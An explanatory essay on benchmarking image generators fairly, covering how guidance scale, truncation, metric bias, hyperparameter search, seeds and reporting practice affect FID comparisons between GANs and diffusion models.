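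A table of copied scores can also hide differences in model size and computation. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, the largest GAN, GAT-XL/2, has 602 million weights and scores 2.18 with one pass per image. SiT-XL/2 has 675 million and scores 2.06 with 500 passes. For most users, a difference of 0.12 would not justify 500 times as many passes per image, even if the seed were certain not to have caused it.

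GANs also tend to need fewer weights. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review that plots FID against model size, they typically have 100 to 200 million weights, while diffusion models with comparable FID have 400 to 700 million. The diffusion models become more competitive as images get larger. A GAN's count depends on whether it includes the discriminator, which is needed only for training. For CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has 18 million weights in its generator and 125 million in its discriminator.

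GANs' other advantage, generating an image in one pass, is no longer unique to them. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for a one-step model that is not a GAN, against 2.18 for GAT-XL/2. A smaller version of the one-step model, with 133 million weights, scores 1.52. All these scores are close to or below the 1.68 for real validation photographs, so the differences are weak evidence of which images look better.

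### Settings chosen after training

FID also depends on settings that take effect only when the finished model generates images. For diffusion models the important one is the guidance scale. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction c that takes the requested class into account and another, u, that ignores it. Classifier-free guidance then combines them:

guided prediction = u + w (c − u)

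where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns c, and there is no guidance. If c is 3 and u is 2, a scale of 1.5 gives 3.5 and a scale of 7 gives 9. Larger values push the image further towards what is typical of its class, which makes it clearer but reduces variety. Each step needs two predictions, which is why SiT takes 500 passes for 250 steps.

For the smaller SiT-B/2, Dufour and colleagues measured an average FID of 34.74 without guidance and 7.42 with the best guidance scale. They searched scales between 1 and 2 for each trained network, which took about 14 FID measurements and no retraining. Tuning this one setting lowered FID by 79%, more than the 64% by which 100 tuning trials improved WGAN on CIFAR-10. It also changed the ranking of training runs, with a rank correlation of only 0.73 between the scores with and without guidance.

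Whether a GAN beats a diffusion model can depend on whether the diffusion model uses guidance. Without guidance, SiT-XL/2 has an FID of 8.26, so GAT-XL/2 looks almost four times better at 2.18 (lower is better). With guidance, SiT-XL/2 reaches 2.06 and is slightly ahead. Since users can turn guidance on, the second comparison is more useful, provided that the table also shows how many network passes each image takes.

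Giving every model the same guidance scale doesn't make the test fair. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* compared models at a scale of 7, a common value for text-to-image systems, and again at their own recommended scales:

| Model | FID at scale 7 | FID at recommended scale |
|---|---|---|
| SiT | 22.44 | 3.83 (scale 1.5) |
| iMF-XL/2, one step | 4.07 | 3.85 (scale 6) |

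At scale 7, iMF seems more than five times better than SiT because 7 is close to iMF's optimal scale and far from SiT's. Training every model at the same learning rate distorts comparisons in the same way.

The guidance scale with the best FID may not produce the images people like best. When the scale for SiT rose from 1.5 to 7, FID got much worse, but PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, rose from 20.2 to 20.8. Developers who choose the scale by FID are tuning to the same metric they will later use to compare their models.

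GANs have a similar control called truncation, which Brock and colleagues used in BigGAN. The generator trains on ordinary Gaussian random numbers, but when it makes the final images, the program redraws any input number whose absolute value is above a threshold. A threshold of 1 reduces the standard deviation of the inputs from 1 to 0.54, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces it to 0.28. Inputs near the center were the most common in training, so the images get better on average but less varied. StyleGAN models do something similar by moving an intermediate code towards its average.

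Truncation can raise or lower FID. The two one-feature generators from the explanation of FID both scored 0.41, with means off by 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 1. If truncation shrinks their spread by 30%, the wide one improves to 0.25 and the narrow one worsens to 0.59. Truncation therefore doesn't improve the FID of a GAN with too little variety. The original StyleGAN paper computed its scores without truncation, and tables that copy such scores may compare an untruncated GAN with a diffusion model whose guidance scale was carefully chosen.

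Some GANs are trained with a form of guidance. StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, a large text-to-image GAN, add a training loss that rewards images a classifier can recognize. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss as the counterpart of guidance in diffusion models. A GAN's score may therefore reflect guidance even when none is applied at generation time.

### A discriminator added to a diffusion model

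One way to compare training objectives fairly is to keep the same network and change only the loss. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) took already trained diffusion models and trained them further with a discriminator in place of the usual squared error. They measured FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Model | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
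| SiT, no guidance | 8.26 | 3.63 | 56% |
| SiT, guidance | 2.06 | 1.53 | 26% |
| JiT, no guidance | 7.17 | 3.57 | 50% |
| JiT, guidance | 1.86 | 1.80 | 3% |

The adversarial loss helped in all four rows, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. The size of the gain depends heavily on guidance. For JiT, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, guidance shrinks the gain from 50% to 3%, and a new training seed can change FID by about 3%. Guidance also seems to provide much of what the discriminator adds.

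The 2025 paper trained such models from scratch. Training diverged with a purely adversarial loss and a standard transformer. The paper's explanation is that the GAN loss constrains only the overall distribution of images, not which random input becomes which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good solutions. Adding a loss that keeps each output close to its input noise stabilized training and gave an FID of 2.38 in one pass. The weight of this new loss also had to be tuned. Too small a value left training stuck in poor solutions, and too large a value made the generator return its input almost unchanged. The best value also shifted with model size until the researchers rescaled the discriminator's gradient.

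### Does FID treat GANs and diffusion models alike?

FID may not compare these families fairly. Dufour and colleagues note that *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* recommended DINOv2 features in place of Inception's because FID tends to rank diffusion models lower than human raters do.

FID can also favor GANs whose discriminator contains a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, because FID relies on a classifier trained on the same photographs. The generator can then learn to match the features that FID measures without making images that look better to people. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), and also found that matching the mix of ImageNet classes lowers FID with no visible gain in quality.

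Huang and colleagues list GANs that use ImageNet features separately in their tables. On faces of 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN has an FID of 2.75, and the three GANs with ImageNet features have FIDs of 2.72, 2.19 and 1.68. R3GAN leads the main list but would be fourth if the lists were merged. It produces more varied images than at least one of these rivals on CIFAR-10, where StyleGAN-XL has the better FID (1.85 against 1.96) but reproduces a smaller share of the real images, with a recall of 0.47 against 0.57.

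*Scalable GANs with Transformers* checked the effect by replacing Inception with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions:

| One-step model | FID | CLIP-FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| GAT-XL/2 after 40 epochs | 2.96 | 2.21 |
| GAT-XL/2 after 60 epochs | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | 3.41 | 3.17 |

After 40 epochs, GAT has a worse FID than StyleGAN-XL but a better CLIP-FID, as one would expect if ImageNet features biased FID in StyleGAN-XL's favor. But StyleGAN-XL also beats MeanFlow, a one-step relative of diffusion models, on both scores, so this bias doesn't explain its whole lead. GAT's discriminator learns to imitate features from DINOv2, a pretrained network, which might bias CLIP-FID in GAT's favor. Diffusion models can also be trained to imitate DINOv2 features, which lowers the FID of SiT-XL/2 from 2.06 to 1.42.

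Both biases favor at least some GANs. If a GAN beats a diffusion model on FID by a small margin, the metric may be responsible, whereas a diffusion model that wins does so despite the biases. Choosing guidance scales to minimize FID has the opposite effect and favors diffusion models.

Human raters avoid the problem with Inception features but can miss a lack of variety. As Semeniuta and colleagues pointed out, raters usually see one sample at a time, so a model that produces a few excellent samples over and over would do well. This matters most for GANs because of their history of mode collapse, and recall suggests that they still trail slightly on variety. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN has a recall of 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for an older BigGAN.

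## How should a comparison be run so that its result can be trusted?

Settings, training length, checkpoints, seeds and scoring code can each change FID by more than a typical new method does, so a comparison has to control all of them. The seven steps below provide most of that control, and each prevents a particular error.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State which score will decide the comparison | Picking whichever score favors the new method once the results are in |
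| 2. Write down the search range of every setting | A rival loses because nobody tried the values that suit it |
| 3. Give every model the same tuning budget | Extra tries look like a better method |
| 4. Choose settings and checkpoints on validation data | Luck on the test images counts as quality |
| 5. Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds | One lucky run makes a mediocre setting look good |
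| 6. Score all models with the same code and reference images | A different resizing filter looks like a better generator |
| 7. Report every run, including the failures | An unstable method looks steady |

### What "better" means

A claim that one GAN is better than another can refer to their scores after a long search, after a short search, or with default settings. A group that will spend months on one model needs to know the best score each GAN can reach after a long search. Someone adapting a GAN to new photographs on a single GPU needs the scores after a short search, and someone who will run the code as downloaded needs the scores with default settings. These scores can rank the models differently, as they did for the two sentiment classifiers that swapped places after about ten tries.

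The statistic used to summarize the runs also matters. Lucic and colleagues list the best score, the mean or median, and the worst score as sensible targets. On CIFAR-10, LSGAN has a worse mean score than the NS GAN because a few of its runs failed, but its median is probably better. Anyone who chooses between the mean and median after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner.

To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers also have to state the largest difference they would ignore, because finding no significant difference may only mean that there were too few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) covers equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin. In the 2018 study, the NS GAN and WGAN differed by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 over 50 runs each, with a 95% confidence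 interval of about 2.5 to 4.1. They are equivalent if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 2.

### Search ranges can decide the ranking

The clearest evidence that tuning can change a ranking comes from optimizers. Adam divides each averaged slope by a measure of how large recent slopes were, plus a constant ε that prevents division by zero and that most people leave at 0.00000001. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam produced worse classifiers than simpler optimizers. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated one of these experiments and got the same ranking. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. In a similar test based on another group's benchmark, Adam did worse than plain momentum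 when they tuned only the learning rate, but better when they tuned everything.

Adam could not have lost to momentum in a search that reached large values of ε and had enough tries. When ε is very large, Adam divides every slope by almost the same number and behaves like momentum, so momentum is a special case of Adam. Large values were also useful in practice. Across four tasks, the best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude, and Choi and colleagues got their best ImageNet classifier with an ε of 9,475, using a close relative of Adam.

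A GAN loss with a gradient penalty reduces to the loss without one when the penalty weight is zero, but a search that starts at 0.1 never tests that case. The 2018 study tuned WGAN-GP's penalty weight between 0.1 and 100. Anyone who reused that range for R3GAN would miss 0.005, the weight its developers chose for CIFAR-10.

Using the same search ranges for every model is not fair, because settings with the same name can need very different values or even have different units. Choi and colleagues instead ran a wide search for each optimizer, used the results to set a narrower final range, and checked that the best values lay well inside it. They published both sets of ranges.

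A best value at the edge of the range usually means that the range is too narrow, but sometimes it is a sign that training is becoming unstable. Dufour and colleagues trained about 400 SiT networks with ten learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Without guidance, the highest rate had the best average FID at all four model sizes, but 3 of the 10 smallest models and 1 of the 10 largest diverged at that rate. With guidance, the best rates were around 0.0002 to 0.0003. They therefore advise people to tune with the same version of FID that they plan to report.

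Even when search ranges are published, developers have an advantage with their own method, because they know from months of work which values are worth trying. Dodge and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how much such experience has narrowed a range. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, recommends giving the baseline the same attention as the new method, whether the tuning is manual or automatic. One easy safeguard is to include the baseline's published settings in the search, as Kurach and colleagues did with 24 published settings, so that the tuned baseline can't do worse than its defaults on the validation data. A more complete safeguard is to have a group with no method of its own run the comparison.

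### Random search and Bayesian search

A grid of five values for each of three settings, including the learning rate, takes 125 runs but tests only five learning rates. Random search picks a new value for every setting in each run, so the same 125 runs test 125 learning rates. This helps most when one setting matters far more than the others, as the generator's learning rate did in the particle physics study.

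Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries settings whose predicted scores are good or very uncertain. This may find good values in fewer runs, but each round has to wait for the last one to finish. The best-of-k formula also no longer applies, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution, and later settings in a Bayesian search are usually better than earlier ones. Lucic and colleagues tried both random and Bayesian search on their GANs and got comparable results. Random search is better for comparing models, because the same runs also show how each model would do on a smaller budget.

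The result of a comparison depends partly on luck in the hyperparameter search. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They repeated random, grid and Bayesian searches 20 times each, with up to 200 tries per search. The final score varied about as much between repeated searches as between different initial weights.

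### Trials or GPU time

An equal budget can mean the same number of settings or the same amount of computing time, and the two can favor different models. In the example used to explain the best-of-k curve, method A has a better expected FID than method B after four runs each, 48.6 against 51.9. But if a run of A takes twice as long, A completes only two runs in the time B completes four. A's expected FID is then 65.6, much worse than B's 51.9.

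Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal with a real sentiment classifier. They compared three ways of turning words into numbers: a fixed table of word vectors, a pretrained language model that stayed fixed, and the same language model trained further on the task. With less than two hours of computing, the fixed table did best. Between about six hours and a day, the fixed language model did best, and with ten days, the further-trained model did best. Earlier researchers' advice to keep the language model fixed was right only for the middle range of computing times.

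Equal time doesn't guarantee equally thorough searches either, because some models take longer to train or fail more often and so get fewer useful tries. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of prediction models for biomedical tables, gives every model the same time limit but also reports how many settings each one tried and how many of those produced a score.

A comparison needs a rule for counting failed runs. Choi and colleagues counted only tries that ended with a finite loss, and continued the search until they had enough. For GANs, this would hide the computing time spent on failed runs. If half the runs of a model diverge, 100 successful tries require about 200 runs. Counting the failures is fairer to the person who pays for the computing time. Publishing the best-of-k curve along with the average time per run lets readers convert between number of runs and computing time.

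Either kind of budget still puts a model with more settings at a disadvantage, as in the 2018 study. Dodge and colleagues offer a partial solution. If a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner would not change the conclusion, but if the model with the large budget wins, the budget may be the reason. The developers of a new method can therefore make their claim much safer by giving the baseline two or four times as many tries. If the new method still wins, unequal tuning effort cannot explain the result, although a poor search range could.

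### Tuning on validation data

The best of many settings looks better than it is, just as the best of many checkpoints does. If 100 settings are all equally good and FID varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.9, the best of 100 single runs will appear about 2.3 points better than it is. Training each setting with five seeds and averaging the scores, as Hazimeh and Ponomareva did, reduces this bias to about 1 point. Scoring the winner on separate test images removes the part of the bias that comes from the validation images, and retraining it with new seeds removes the part that comes from the seeds.

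A separate test set can't correct a bad choice of setting, however. In overtuning, a longer search finds a setting that scores better on the validation data but worse on new data. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for models that make predictions from tables. The average score peaked at 0.50 to 0.53 after 500 to 750 random settings, then fell to between 0.49 and 0.51 after 4,000.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measured what reduces overtuning in classifiers. When overtuning occurred, it was about 39% smaller if the search scored each setting with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of one held-out set. In five-fold cross-validation, the model trains five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data for scoring. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced overtuning by about 34%. Five rounds of cross-validation require 25 training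 runs per setting, which is unrealistic for an image generator. Averaging a few seeds for only the five or ten best settings is a substitute that takes less compute.

### How many seeds

A reader can use the threshold of 2.77 times the seed spread to judge whether to believe a gap between two single runs. Researchers planning an experiment instead need to know how many runs it takes to reliably detect a difference of a given size.

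Suppose each model gets n runs and both have a seed spread of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 times that. If the true difference Δ is exactly at this limit, the measured one will fall short half the time. For the experiment to succeed 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), Δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard deviations:

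Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

For the NS GAN on CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.9, so detecting a true difference of 1 point takes 13 runs per model (15.7 × 0.81 = 12.7). Detecting a difference of half a point would take 51, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The next table applies the formula to the seed spreads reported earlier.

| Model | Seed spread | Runs per model to detect 2% | 5% | 10% |
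|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, ImageNet | 1.3% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| NS GAN, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 3.7% | 54 | 9 | 3 |

These figures assume a known σ. Estimating it from the same runs takes about one extra run per model, and a single run gives no estimate. Dufour and colleagues suggest a looser rule, in which N seeds can resolve a gap of 2σ/√N. The rule doesn't account for uncertainty in both of the averages being compared, and an experiment that follows it could still miss a real difference of that size.

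Many papers use three seeds, which is rarely enough. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) shows this in a comparison of training methods for image classifiers. With three pairs of runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, instead of about 2 with many pairs. Even if the new method wins all three pairs, a test that counts wins gives a p-value of 0.25, because if the two methods were identical, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time. Getting the p-value below 0.05 takes at least six pairs, and with six the new method must win them all.

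Pairing makes each run more informative. The two models in a pair share a seed, so they see the same data order and random noise, and the analysis uses only the difference within pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of runs falls by about half, from 13 to 7 in the example. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing wherever possible, though their appendix overstates the gain because it adds the two models' standard deviations instead of their variances. If the two networks have different designs, sharing initial weights does little good. Only the data order and the noise can then match, so the correlation may be low.

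### Tuning once and reseeding everything else

Retraining one chosen setting many times doesn't reveal how lucky the search was. A complete test would repeat the whole search for every run, which few people can afford. Bouthillier and colleagues measured what happens if researchers search once and then retrain the result k times. The k scores share whatever luck the search had, so they are correlated. With an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

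k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.1, 13 runs are worth about 6, and no number of runs is worth more than 10.

The correlation depends on how much changes between runs. Varying only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, was never worth more than about two complete searches in the five tasks. Also varying the data split, data order and every other random choice was worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete searches. None of the five tasks involved a generative model, but the advice to vary every source of randomness takes no extra compute to follow and fits what Dufour and colleagues found with SiT.

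### One scoring program for everything

A comparison should score every model with the same resizing code, reference photographs and number of generated images. A score copied from another paper is comparable only if that paper used the same procedure. Publishing the trained generator, or the 50,000 images used to compute its score, lets others rescore the model later with different code or a better metric.

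The training software should match too. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and from different versions of PyTorch, so they held both constant. For one of their five tasks, they still could not get identical results from two runs with the same seeds.

### Reporting the spread and the failures

A plus-or-minus figure is useful only if readers know whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which random choices it covers. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) is a good example. For each of its quantitative tables and figures, it lists how many training seeds were used and which ones, and it marks single-seed results as having no estimate of variance.

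Detecting occasional failures takes many runs. If 7% of LSGAN's runs fail, as estimated earlier, there is a 48% chance that ten runs will include no failures. Ten successes in ten runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. With 100 successes in 100 runs, that limit falls to about 3%.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing models by the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. This measure handles failed runs well because a failed run counts as a loss, however bad its FID. They call A better only if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends past 75%. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, 75% means that the averages are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. By their calculation, detecting a difference of that size with only a 5% chance of missing it takes 29 runs per model. The formula above, which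 allows a 20% chance, gives 18.

They then tested three decision rules in simulations based on their five tasks:

| Rule for declaring A better | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| A wins in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| A's average over 50 runs is ahead by a typical published gain | under 5% | about 90% |
| A's probability of winning passes the test above, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

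The second rule misses so much because it requires a fixed gap of about two standard deviations, no matter how many runs there are. More runs help only if the threshold shrinks as the averages become more precise.

### How many papers follow these rules

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference against a reporting checklist they had written, and found that no paper reported every item.

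| Reported in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best settings found | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of settings tried | 10% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

So most readers could learn which settings worked best but not how thoroughly researchers had searched for them. Reporting has since improved in some respects. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five large AI conferences. The share that published both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists. But published code doesn't show how many settings the researchers tried for each model.

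No comparable count seems to exist for generative models. Hazimeh and Ponomareva wrote in 2023 that much of the GAN literature used a single seed and manual tuning with no stated budget. Recent papers on diffusion models suggest that single runs are still common, although a handful of examples can't show how common. Many of them include a conference checklist with a question about error bars:

- *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "No", because each FID needs 50,000 images.
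- *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026) also answers "No", citing standard practice and the cost for an academic computing cluster.
- *CLaW* (2026), on hidden watermarks in generated images, reports no repeated runs for lack of computing power.
- *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers "Yes", but its ImageNet results come from single evaluations.
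- *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) has several seeds for handwritten digits and one training run each for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces.

In the last two cases, the error bars are missing for the largest images, which take the most compute. The same checklist has a question on whether the paper specifies the settings and how the researchers chose them, but it doesn't require the number of settings tried for each baseline. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) includes a stricter checklist, which covers the number and range of values tried for each setting, the criterion for choosing among them, and the number of runs behind each result. Even this checklist doesn't require papers to report a separate tuning budget for each baseline, which readers need to judge whether the comparison was fair.

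### When the models are too large to retrain

The compute required is a serious objection to repeating runs. One CIFAR-10 run of R3GAN takes 32 GPU-days, so 13 runs each of two such models would take 832 GPU-days, not counting tuning. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) used ten seeds for its small experiments but found the image experiments harder to repeat because the models need long training to converge.

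The objection is weaker for papers that change only how a finished model generates images, as *Feedback Guidance* does. No retraining is needed, so the relevant noise is the spread between samples. For SiT this was 0.4%, so a gap of about 1.1% between two single scores is significant. Testing the method on two or three different trained networks is still worthwhile, since it may help some more than others.

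For methods that do change training, one option is to tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones. Dufour and colleagues did this with a rule that adjusts the learning rate to the network's width. The best rate was about the same at all four sizes of SiT. Three neighboring rates, spanning a factor of 1.7, gave equally good results, so a coarse search was enough. But their runs lasted only 100,000 steps, and they tested no GANs. Without such a rule, a larger model can diverge, as the transformer GAN did when it kept the smaller model's learning rate.

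A group with only one run per model can still apply the 2.77 rule by using a published seed spread as its noise level. Dufour and colleagues offer an online calculator that puts an error bar on any FID, though the spread they measured for SiT is probably too small for GANs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* uses a public collection of 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different seed, which lets anyone study seed effects without training a model. A similar collection of GANs would give every later paper a measured value of σ.

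Many people can share the work of checking results independently. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, a 19-day event in which volunteers used AI coding agents to retest papers from a major machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single retest, like a single training run, can be misleading.
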